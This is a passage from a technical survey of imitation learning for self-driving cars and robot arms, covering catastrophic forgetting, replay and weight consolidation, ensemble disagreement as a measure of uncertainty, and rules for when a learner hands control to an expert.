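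The second is elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the weights that mattered for earlier skills. Training minimises

```
error on new data + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²
```

where θ_i is the current value of weight i and θ*_i is its value after the earlier training. F_i estimates how strongly the network's output on old examples depends on that weight. An important weight is held in place as if by a stiff spring, while unimportant ones can move freely to fit the new data.

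The table shows how far each car drove on the first training track, which is 1,925 metres long, and when it first completed a separate test track in all three attempts.

| Training data and protection | Distance, round 1 | Distance, round 2 | Test track completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | whole track | 9 m | never, in 4 rounds |
| New data, weight consolidation | 501 m | 38 m | never, in 10 rounds |
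| New data, weight consolidation, 23 old examples | whole track | whole track | round 2 |
| All data (SafeDAgger) | whole track | whole track | round 4 |

The car trained only on new data went from finishing the track to leaving the road almost immediately. Weight consolidation alone didn't prevent a similar collapse, though that car recovered and completed the test track in two of three attempts in round ten. Adding 23 old examples to weight consolidation prevented the collapse. It is less certain that this method beats keeping all the data, despite the result of two rounds against four. Each car trained on different data, Kamrani and colleagues warn that the person's corrections may have varied in quality, and distances in round 1 ranged from 501 metres to the whole track.

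The collapse shows that discarding data can destroy an imitation policy even though the labels stay fixed. In this experiment, the new examples came mostly from difficult places, so the car forgot how to drive on easy road. Once a learner drives well, however, its newest data are nearly all easy, and dangerous states are missing. The same mechanism should then make the policy forget how to handle danger, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate that.

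The two protections might not preserve rare skills either. In the previous section's worked example, 0.4% of all stored states were dangerous, so a random buffer of 23 states has about a 9% chance of containing any dangerous ones. The importance scores F_i have the same weakness. Kamrani and colleagues estimated them from 80 old examples, and 80 random states from the worked example would include a dangerous one about 27% of the time. Without a dangerous example, a weight that matters only for emergency braking would get a low score, and later training could change it freely.

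### The same collapse in a large robot model

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, found a similar pattern in a much larger model, which controls a simulated robot arm from images and written instructions. They collected expert demonstrations that began in states where a separate predictor flagged that the robot needed help. Before the extra training, the robot succeeded in 59.8% of 500 trials. Training on the new demonstrations together with all the old data raised this to 72.4%, while the same number of demonstrations from ordinary starting positions raised it only to 60.2%.

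Training on the new demonstrations alone cut success to 28.4%. Even on the five tasks the demonstrations came from, success fell from 32.0% to 0.4%. This is probably because the demonstrations began partway through a task and so contained few examples of how to start it. A policy trained only on recoveries may fail before it reaches the situations where they would help.

Karli and Fitzgerald then tried gentler training on the new data alone. Success was 62.8% with a learning rate at most a thousandth of the usual peak, and 61.4% when they added weight consolidation. In both cases the policy kept its old skills but learned little from the new demonstrations. Mixing in old data worked better, provided it covered the behaviours worth keeping. Replaying data from only the five weak tasks lowered success on the other five from 87.6% to 83.6%, while replaying data from all the tasks raised it to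 95.6%.

Other papers on large robot models disagree about how serious forgetting is. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) trained real robots on one task after another, and scores on the first two tasks fell to 20.0 and 0.0. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pretrained models forget less than expected. Both papers study whole tasks that the robot has stopped training on, so neither settles whether a robot forgets rare situations within a task it is still practising.

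### Language models and their own answers

Researchers have studied forgetting in language models in more detail, mostly by training a model on a new task and testing it on old ones. A model could pass all of these tests and still get worse in rare dangerous states.

Two papers first released in 2025 found that models forget less when they train on their own answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic puzzles. Fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers raised its accuracy on the puzzles by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks, including safety tests, by an average of 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points without lowering its scores on the other tasks. Training on answers generated once from the original model did not prevent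 forgetting, but refreshing those answers at the start of each pass through the data nearly did.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage in language models and in a robot that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. They could predict forgetting from how much the model's outputs on the new task differed from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models.

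That result may not carry over to DAgger, even though DAgger also trains on on-policy data. In these experiments the model produced the training targets as well, so every update strengthened something it already did fairly often. In DAgger the learner supplies only the states and the expert supplies the labels. The most valuable label in a dangerous state is one the learner would not have chosen. Shenfeld and colleagues' image task supports the view that the targets matter. A network fine-tuned on fixed labels, constructed to be correct while staying as close as possible to its original outputs, forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

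In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar studied the arrangement most like DAgger, in which a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every next word. They compared this with training on answers the teacher wrote, keeping everything else the same. The average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers made much less difference, and at equal learning rates the students trained on the teacher's answers usually forgot slightly less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports more forgetting with teacher-written answers, but the two methods it compared also differed in what the student had to match.

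The importance of the learning rate fits the results from Pong and the robot arm, where smaller updates did less damage. The training data lacks examples of states the learner doesn't visit, and the size of the updates helps determine how much harm this does. On-policy data alone therefore does not protect DAgger policies from forgetting.

### Forgetting within a single task

A car can forget rare dangers even while its task stays the same. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani et al., 2026) studies this kind of forgetting in language models. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem, and the model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong. Problems the model has mastered therefore drop out of the effective training data, much as near misses do when a car learns to brake.

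To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the original model on them. One copy trained on the answers in the order the first model produced them, and the other trained on them in shuffled order. Both copies trained on the same examples, so a difference between them can't be due to missing data or a different overall share of any kind of problem.

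Forgetting here means the gap between a model's best accuracy so far on each problem and its current accuracy, averaged over all problems. The copy trained in the original order forgot more than the shuffled copy in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model learning to program, the gap was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The ordered copies reached higher peak accuracy on individual problems but ended with lower overall accuracy in four of the six cases. DAgger avoids this damage from data order if it retrains from scratch each round.

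Shen and colleagues then added replay to the reinforcement learning itself. They stored past successes and replayed them more often for problems the model had rarely solved at its last attempt. A waiting period stopped the same few problems from returning repeatedly. Replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, the gap fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points, and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. These comparisons were with training without replay, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from favouring rare successes.

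In the eighth setting, a number puzzle, the ordinary model showed almost no forgetting by this measure, but only because it had stopped improving early. As it lost the ability to solve some problems, it no longer produced correct answers to learn from. Replay raised its accuracy from 31.8% to 58.6%. A DAgger learner has a better chance of recovering, because the expert labels a state no matter how badly the learner acts there.

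## How does an ensemble show what a policy has not learned?

Shen and colleagues could tell which problems their language model had forgotten by marking its answers. An engineer can check a driving policy the same way in any state the expert has labelled, by comparing the policy's action with the label. In other states, the engineer needs a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right action. One option is to train several networks, called an ensemble, for the same task and compare the actions they propose. The spread of those actions is the ensemble disagreement.

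### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car on an unusual road layout, where more driving on similar roads would reduce the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task or the expert, and more data would not remove it. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues' example is a junction with a blocked view, where the car can't tell whether another vehicle is about to appear, however often it has driven there. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, point out that unlimited sensing would remove this uncertainty. The expert can also cause aleatoric uncertainty, as when an instructor brakes at some amber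 lights and drives through others, which gives mixed labels for nearly identical states.

The distinction affects what the expert should label. Labels on the unusual layout would teach the car to drive there, whereas even a thousand more at the amber light would show the same mixture. A single network doesn't separate the two cases well, because the probabilities it outputs for each action mostly reflect how mixed the labels were. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such policies are often overconfident when conditions change.

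### Why networks differ where data is thin

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs match the labels. If the dataset has thousands of open-road examples labelled with almost no braking, any network that fits them must output almost no braking there, whatever its starting weights. But the dataset may have only three examples of a pedestrian 12 metres away with the car at full speed, or none. Many functions fit the rest of the data equally well but give different answers for this state. The random starting weights and the order of the training batches determine which one a network learns.

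Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) mapped this effect on a simulated pendulum in *EnsembleDAgger*, a method that uses disagreement to help decide when the learner may act. They trained ten networks to imitate a controller that balances the pendulum. The networks agreed closely around the states the controller had labelled and disagreed more further away. A pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and its speed, so one can draw the whole map, which is impossible for camera images.

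For an ensemble of K networks, let a_k(s) be the action that network k proposes in state s. The mean and variance are

```
mean:      ā(s) = (1/K) · Σ a_k(s)
variance:  v(s) = (1/K) · Σ (a_k(s) − ā(s))²
```

Suppose five networks each output a brake pressure between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). In the second and third situations below, the expert would brake fully.

| Situation | Outputs of the five networks | Mean | Variance |
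|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| Pedestrian ahead, networks disagree | 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Pedestrian ahead, all wrong together | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00004 |

The variance in the second row is 2,000 times that on the open road, so almost any threshold would flag the state. In the third row the variance is the same as on the open road, although the car is about to hit someone. The variance measures how far the networks are from their own mean, which may be far from the expert's action a*. The two quantities add up to the networks' average squared error:

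```
average squared error = (ā − a*)² + v
```

In the second row this gives 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33, and in the third 0.9025 + 0.00004, or about 0.90. The variance therefore reveals the smaller error but misses the larger one.

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake because they share the same inputs. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that its driving ensemble, which predicts the next observation, may show no disagreement about vehicles hidden from view. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an ensemble receives only the first camera frame and a list of planned actions, so its predictions stay the same even if the scene changes later.

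The five networks also share their training data. If they are too small to fit both the open road and a few near misses, all five may learn the answer that suits the open road. Dilution would then produce the third row of the table rather than the second.

### Separating disagreement from randomness

When the networks are trained on squared error, the variance among their outputs largely excludes aleatoric uncertainty. Given enough examples of the amber light, each network learns to output the instructor's average brake pressure, so the networks agree. That average may be a poor action, but more labels wouldn't change it.

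Networks that output probabilities need a different calculation. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, start from the standard formula:

```
epistemic = entropy of the averaged prediction
            − average entropy of the individual predictions
```

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a choice between braking and not braking, it is 1 bit at fifty-fifty and 0 when one action is certain. At the amber light, every network might give braking a probability of 50%. The averaged prediction and each network's prediction then both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. In front of an unfamiliar obstacle, half the networks might be certain that the car should brake and the other half certain that it shouldn't. The averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's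 prediction has an entropy of zero, so the full bit is epistemic.

### Four ways to get different answers

An ensemble is useful only if its members can differ. The table compares four common ways of producing K different outputs.

| Method | What makes the outputs differ | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Random starting weights and batch order | Train and run K networks | Networks may end up too similar |
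| Bootstrapped data | Each network trains on a different random part of the data | Train and run K networks | Each network gets fewer rare examples |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random units switched off in each run | Train one network, run it K times | The spread depends on the dropout rate |
| Fixed random priors | A different untrained network added to each trained one | Train K networks, run 2K | Someone has to choose the scale of the random part |

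Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, and that the spread from ensembles and dropout can follow label noise more closely than the amount of data. Abouelazm and colleagues save computation by giving several small output networks one shared image encoder. But if the encoder turns a pedestrian and a lamp post into the same features, the output networks may all agree in treating the pedestrian as a lamp post.

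Bootstrapping amplifies disagreement between networks about rare states. If each example has a one-half probability of entering each of ten networks' datasets, a near miss that occurred once has about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching all ten, so some networks will have learned from it and others won't. With 400 similar near misses, each network gets about 200, and all ten can learn the same response. With only three, one network in eight gets none on average, which helps detection but makes that network drive worse. Bootstrapping also can't add variety that the data lack, so if no stored label involves hard braking, none of the networks' datasets will include it.

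Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units on each pass, normally to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this while the car drives, feeding the same camera image through the network perhaps twenty times with different units off each time, and takes the mean and variance of the outputs. Switching off more units makes the outputs vary more, so the dropout rate affects the apparent uncertainty. Lee and colleagues learn the rate during training instead of choosing it by hand, and they add a second output that estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

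With fixed random priors, network k's action is

```
a_k(s) = f_k(s) + β · p_k(s)
```

where training changes f_k but never p_k, a network left at its random starting weights. β sets the strength of the random part. Suppose β is 1, the label is full braking, and two priors output 0.3 and −0.2. The trainable parts must learn to output 0.7 and 1.2 to compensate. Where there are no labels, nothing forces them to compensate, so the difference between the priors tends to remain. This gives the networks a reason to disagree even when their data are identical.

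### The link to Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts by similarity to labelled examples and gives a variance for every prediction. Menda and colleagues describe their ensemble as an approximation to one. If k(s, s′) is the similarity of two states, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the variance in a new state s is

```
v(s) = 1 − k(s, S) · (K_SS + λI)⁻¹ · k(S, s)
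```

S is the set of labelled states, K_SS is the table of similarities among them, I is the identity matrix, and λ allows for noise in the labels. With a single labelled state and λ = 0.01, the variance is about 0.01 at that state, 0.75 at a state with similarity 0.5, and 1 far away. The expert's actions don't appear in the formula, so once the similarity measure is fixed, only the positions of the labelled states affect the variance.

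Menda and colleagues tested the approximation by fitting a wavy curve to eight noise-free points. Judged by eye, the ensembles resembled the Gaussian process more closely than Monte Carlo dropout did. This is modest evidence because they rescaled each method's spread to the same total before comparing. The comparison therefore tests where the uncertainty is high but not how high, and a threshold depends on both. Exact mathematical links between networks and Gaussian processes apply to idealised cases, such as infinitely wide networks.

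An ensemble that perfectly approximated a Gaussian process would also be less useful here. With a fixed similarity measure, more data can never raise a Gaussian process's variance. The variance at a labelled near miss therefore stays low however many open-road states are added later, so it can't reveal dilution or forgetting. Real networks may fail to fit that near miss, or may later forget it, and their predictions for it can then differ.

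### Rare events that stay uncertain

The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions with up to four other vehicles. The car received a reward of 1 for reaching the far side and −1 for a collision. Ten networks, each with a random prior and its own bootstrapped replay buffer, estimated the future reward of each action. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by the mean.

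After about a million training steps, this ratio averaged 0.04 for the chosen actions, and 99% of values were below 0.15. When the ratio exceeded a threshold of 0.2 for every available action, the car gave way and could brake harder than usual.

The trained car still collided occasionally, even in test traffic generated the same way as the training traffic. In one collision it braked too late, and the uncertainty rose sharply while it was choosing the wrong actions. With the threshold switched on, the car braked in time and had no collisions in those test episodes. The threshold also prevented most collisions when the other vehicles drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training.

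Hoel and colleagues explain that rare states seldom update the networks, so the trainable parts never adapt to their fixed priors and the networks continue to disagree. This disagreement can show that the networks haven't yet learned what to do in a rare near miss, even when a detector that only checks the dataset for similar states could classify it as familiar. Hoel and colleagues suggest using the disagreement to direct further training, but they didn't try this.

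Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare the uncertainty with how often the networks had trained on each state, or run the ensemble without priors. Dividing by the expected reward may also exaggerate the effect. A standard deviation of 0.04 gives a ratio of 0.04 when the expected reward is 1, but a ratio of 0.2 when the expected reward is 0.2. So the ratio can rise as a crash becomes more likely, even if the networks don't disagree more.

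The result may be weaker in imitation learning. Q-networks partly compute their own targets, so ten of them can train towards ten different targets, while ten DAgger policies share the expert's label and may agree after fewer examples. Disagreement also may not always reveal forgetting. It will rise as the skill fades if later updates push each network in a different direction, but if thousands of open-road examples push them all towards not braking, they will lose the skill together and still agree.

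Training ten networks can take less than ten times as long as training one. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained a similar ensemble for highway driving in 72 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 36 hours for a single network. They set β to 50, while the junction study used 1, so the right scale seems to depend on the task.

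### When several actions are right

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a short sequence of actions is left. A diffusion policy can learn that an obstacle can be passed on the left or the right, whereas a network trained on squared error would learn the average of the two paths and drive into the obstacle.

This flexibility makes variance harder to interpret. Suppose three of five policies steer around an obstacle at −0.5 (left) and two at 0.5 (right). The variance is 0.24, three times that of the braking networks that disagreed, although every policy would avoid the obstacle. The mean action, −0.1, may hit it. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) raises this objection to ensembles, and *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) gives evidence that policies can split in this way. In its experiment, a robot could turn a T-shaped block clockwise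 or anticlockwise, and every training batch contained both equally often. Each of ten separately trained policies still turned the block almost always in one direction, and the preferred direction differed between policies. An ensemble of these policies would disagree strongly even in a state with plenty of data.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble of diffusion policies in simulated surgery. The ensemble's variance rose when the robot dropped its needle, when the camera had a poor view, and when the practice tissue moved after the needle had gone in. Moving the tissue before the needle went in didn't always raise the variance, probably because the training data included many tissue positions. The alarm for the dropped needle came 22 time steps late, even though they used the highest variance from 12 runs. They acknowledge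 that their measure can be distorted by aleatoric noise or when several actions are valid.

Römer and colleagues try to avoid the problem by comparing policies while an action is still being generated. Their policies use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network outputs a velocity that moves the random numbers towards an action. One policy generates an action, and at each step the method measures how differently a second policy would move the same half-finished action. If both policies have learned both ways round an obstacle, their velocities should match even when their final actions differ. This wouldn't help with the T-shaped block, where each policy had largely dropped one direction.

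Across three robot models, the rank correlation between low disagreement and task success was between 0.44 and 0.71 with this measure, compared with −0.12 to 0.50 with the plain distance between finished actions. When detecting failures on a real robot, two policies reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failures and successes) of 73% and took 1.53 times as long as one policy to produce an action. Four policies reached 78% but took 2.48 times as long as one.

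The form of the policy can also make disagreement uninformative. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) rewards a learner for staying where an ensemble agrees. With one form of policy, disagreement often stayed below the threshold set on expert data, so the learner received the reward almost everywhere.

### Can disagreement rank situations within one task?

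A high correlation with success on whole tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. Keller and colleagues repeated the test by Römer and colleagues on ten simulated household tasks and got a correlation of 0.75, but the number of training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. The ensemble's result mostly reflected which tasks had little data, which an engineer with task labels could find by counting demonstrations.

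Finding rare dangers in city driving is more like ranking situations within one task, which the two-policy ensemble did little better than chance. Given one failed and one successful start of the same task, its uncertainty was higher for the failed one 55% of the time. The test was hard because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same start. When Keller and colleagues created larger differences, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction, the figure rose to 75%. Some changes, such as mild image noise, raised the uncertainty without doing harm.

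They also tried the Gaussian process formula on the internal features of a single policy, which removes the need for a second policy. Their best version reached 79% on the altered situations. In a separate experiment, each method selected 75 starting situations for expert demonstrations. The policy then succeeded in 61.8% of trials with the Gaussian process, 61.9% with the ensemble and 54.7% with random selection. The ensemble sometimes selected situations that already had demonstrations, so on average only 69 of its 75 selections brought new ones. The Gaussian process never did this, because its variance at a state drops as soon as that state is added to the labelled set.

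## When should an uncertain learner call the expert?

Keller and colleagues used uncertainty to choose where new demonstrations should start. Most methods instead use it during the drive, to decide whether the learner or the expert controls the car and which states go into the dataset. Their designers mostly wanted to prevent crashes during training or save the expert's time, but these rules also determine how many dangerous states the learner trains on.

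*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) describes a procedure that most of these methods share. The learner is in control while a program computes a warning signal, such as ensemble disagreement. If the signal crosses a threshold, the expert takes over. The learner then adds the expert's labels to its dataset and retrains.

```
for each round:
    at each step of the drive:
        compute the warning signal in state s
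        if the signal is above the threshold, the expert acts
        otherwise the learner acts
        if the storage rule selects s, add (s, expert's action) to D
    retrain the learner on D
```

Papers usually present a method by its warning signal, so the storage rule is easy to overlook. Two methods with the same signal can produce very different datasets if they store data differently. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also separates the choices of who calls for help, when they call, and how much each correction counts in training.

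### Predicting the learner's mistakes

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict when the learner will deviate from the expert. Its training examples are states where the expert's action is known. A state counts as unsafe if

```
(learner's steering − expert's steering)² > τ
```

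Steering ran from −1 to 1 and τ was 0.0025, so a difference of more than 0.05 counted as unsafe. About 22% of the initial training examples were unsafe. Once trained, the predictor needs only the camera image and the learner's network, so it can run without consulting the expert. When it predicts an unsafe state, the expert drives, and only these states are added to the dataset.

The predictor measures disagreement with the expert, which isn't the same as danger. A steering error of 0.06 is unsafe by this rule even on an empty road. Zhang and Cho also left the brake out of the comparison, although their car could brake. A learner that steered correctly but failed to brake for a pedestrian would have counted as safe.

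Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in the racing simulator TORCS, with 40 other cars on each training track. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 70,000 flagged states. Ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 states per round, from which they drew a random sample of the same size as SafeDAgger's. After the third round, the SafeDAgger learner drove the test tracks perfectly on its own, while the DAgger learner improved more slowly. This suggests that flagged states are more useful for training than random ones, though the methods also differed in who drove during collection.

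The predictor also worked as a safety device. With it switched on, even the initial cloned policy completed the test drives perfectly, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic.

### Doubt as a reason to hand over

Menda and colleagues object that a single limit on the learner's error is too strict far from danger and too loose near it. Their two methods also consider the learner's uncertainty. Both compare the learner's action with the expert's actual action at each step, so they suit experts that are easy to consult, such as programs.

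The first, *DropoutDAgger*, uses Monte Carlo dropout to get several proposed actions and measures the share that lie within a distance τ of the expert's action. If the share is at least p, the car executes the learner's average action. Otherwise it executes the expert's. Suppose five runs propose brake pressures of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and the expert would choose 0.5. The average matches the expert's choice, so a rule that only compared averages would leave the learner in control. But with τ = 0.1, only one run in five is close enough to the expert, so the expert acts if p is above 0.2.

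The first test of DropoutDAgger used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The test measured safety as the reward that the learner and expert earned together, averaged over 50 episodes. DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act without lowering this reward, and its learner improved about as fast as the others.

The second test used a Dubins car, a simplified car with constant speed and a limited turning circle. It had to leave a room 100 metres square through a 20-metre exit, using very noisy distance readings. DropoutDAgger was again safe and produced the best learner. An idealised SafeDAgger, which used the expert's real action instead of a prediction, was also safe, but its learner learned less. UAIL, a driving method, also uses dropout to select states for new training data.

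EnsembleDAgger replaces dropout with an ensemble. The learner acts only if both of these conditions hold:

```
discrepancy rule:  (ā(s) − a*(s))² ≤ τ
doubt rule:        v(s) ≤ χ
```

Here ā is the ensemble's mean action, v is its variance and a* is the expert's action. For the five networks that all wrongly proposed almost no braking, the doubt rule alone would leave the learner in control, but the discrepancy rule would give control to the expert. After training there is usually no expert to compare with, so only the doubt rule is left, and it can't detect this mistake.

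Menda and colleagues compared the two rules on the pendulum, setting the thresholds so that both let the learner act in the same share of states. The doubt rule let it act in states close to labelled ones, while the discrepancy rule let it act in scattered states, often dangerous ones where its output happened to match the expert's. Under the doubt rule, the learner moved the pendulum to the edge of the familiar states, and the expert then took over. Training this way produced a learner that could balance the pendulum from many more starting positions.

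The HalfCheetah experiment used five networks and seven rounds of training, with 100 repeats of each threshold setting. For the same loss in joint reward, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Combining the rules always made the joint system safer, but it improved the learner in only one setting, and only slightly. Because the experiment used reward as a proxy for safety, it shows that doubt helped to avoid poor running, but not that it would help to avoid a rare collision.

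The doubt rule is based on the assumption that unfamiliar states are dangerous because experts keep away from danger. Menda and colleagues point out that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert often has to pass close to danger. The busy shopping street is one such bottleneck. The networks agree there, so the doubt rule puts no limit on the size of the learner's error.

### A human at the gate

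*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a human driver decide when to take over. In DAgger, the driver's commands have no effect some or all of the time. Because people rely on feeling the car respond to their steering, this can feel like a delay and lead them to steer differently. In HG-DAgger, the human has full control from taking over until handing back, and only these stretches go into the dataset.

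The task was to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 examples, then received about 2,000 new labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay spoiled the human's labels.

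In the last round, the HG-DAgger learner avoided unsafe states so well that the human provided fewer labels than planned. The learner therefore receives fewer corrections as it improves, much as in DAgger.

They also tested the policies on a real car among simulated obstacles. Over roughly a kilometre per method, the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and HG-DAgger had neither. The distance is too short to tell whether HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger.

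HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for use after training. Each time the human takes over, the system records the ensemble's doubt, a measure based on the variances of its proposed actions. The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of these takeovers, because the policies by then are most like the final one. Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation by starting the car in states with doubt above or below it.

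| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 |

The learner's doubt was clearly related to risk in this task. Part of the gap may come from cars that started off the road, since starting positions reached six metres from the centre line and each lane was only three metres wide. The threshold was also an average, so unless doubt was the same at every takeover, it was below the threshold at some of them, and the alarm would not have sounded even though the human saw a need to step in.

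### Labelling without a handover

In *DADAgger*, the learner drives the whole way. The program then ranks the visited states by the variance of the learner's proposed actions, estimated with dropout instead of an ensemble, and the expert labels only the top α per cent. Uncertainty therefore affects which states enter the dataset but not who drives.

The experiments in the game Car Racing used five runs of ten rounds for each setting. When the expert labelled 40% of states, every run produced a learner that could complete a lap, even if the states were chosen at random. At 20%, all five runs succeeded when states were chosen by disagreement, compared with two of five when they were chosen at random. The paper's table and text give conflicting results for 10%. On HalfCheetah, labelling 10% of states was enough to match DAgger, though neither method matched the expert.

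The stored actions suggest why this worked. DAgger's dataset consisted mostly of driving straight ahead, while DADAgger's had a much larger share of turns. DADAgger counteracts dilution by keeping near-copies of easy states out of the dataset.

Another experiment started with no data. After 50 rounds, the dataset had only 746 examples, and a policy trained on it from scratch could complete the course. But 30 of the 50 rounds had failed in much the same way. A likely explanation is that the dropout runs agreed on a wrong action, so the expert never labelled that state and the learner repeated the mistake.

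Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, also let the learner finish each episode before the expert labels anything. They select states by their distance from the labelled ones, because actions can vary even in well-covered states when more than one action is right. The expert labels a state if its K-th nearest labelled neighbour is further away than a fixed limit. On simulated robots, the method matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger.

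Like the variance of a Gaussian process, this distance can't reveal forgetting. Once K labelled states lie close to a near miss, the learner never calls the expert there again.

### Too early or too late

An expert who takes over early prevents accidents but also keeps the learner from getting labels in the worst situations. In the extreme case the expert always drives, which is behaviour cloning. In the DropoutDAgger experiments, the learner's performance fell to the level of cloning as the takeover rule became stricter.

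The car in the earlier example travels 2 metres per decision and needs 10 metres to stop. The expert would start braking gently when a pedestrian is 30 metres away, but the learner keeps going at full speed. The table shows which full-speed states would enter the dataset if every method with a handover triggered it at 20 metres.

| Method | Which states it stores | Approach, 30 to 22 m | Late danger, 12 m |
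|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, learner driving alone | All | Yes | Yes |
| SafeDAgger | Those flagged as unsafe | No | No |
| DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger | All | Yes | No |
| HG-DAgger | Those where the human drives | No | No |
| DADAgger | Those with most disagreement | Only if disagreement is high | Only if disagreement is high |

The states leading up to the danger matter because their labels teach the car to brake early, so it never reaches 20 metres at full speed. SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger omit these states and store only the rescue. Khanal and colleagues similarly argue that a robot demonstration that starts where the alarm goes off may teach recovery from a mistake rather than how to avoid it. DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger keep the earlier states, but the expert has to label every state.

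All the methods with a handover miss the late danger at 12 metres. This gap may not matter if the final policy will always have an expert standing by. If the policy will drive alone, a simulator is the obvious place to fill the gap.

*MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different signals identify when a human should take over from a robot. A robot arm had to push a cube on a shelf, and 65 of 100 recorded runs failed. Each method selected 30 runs and proposed a takeover moment in each. A proposal counted as correct if the run failed and the moment fell within a window set for that type of failure.

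Disagreement among three policies was correct 63% of the time, while a signal that tracked the robot's phase of the task was correct 83% of the time. Choosing runs at random would find a failed one 65% of the time, though often at the wrong moment. So disagreement was a modest guide at best. The better signal only works for tasks with a known order of phases, which city driving doesn't have.

The threshold is also hard to set, because a level that suits one task may be useless in another. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) avoids tuning it for each environment by using reach-tubes, which estimate the range of states a system may move through.

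### Do these rules beat a random choice?

Khanal and colleagues compared several of the rules on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input. Each method could add 20 expert demonstrations, retraining the policy from scratch after each one. On three of the ten task-input combinations, they also ran a control in which the expert corrected a randomly chosen failed episode. The table gives success rates in per cent on new starting positions. Diff-DAgger takes its warning signal from a diffusion policy's training error, so it doesn't apply to the grid task.

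| How the method chose corrections | Grid navigation | Pushing a block | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failed episode | 89.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| SafeDAgger | 88.8 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| DropoutDAgger | 88.4 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
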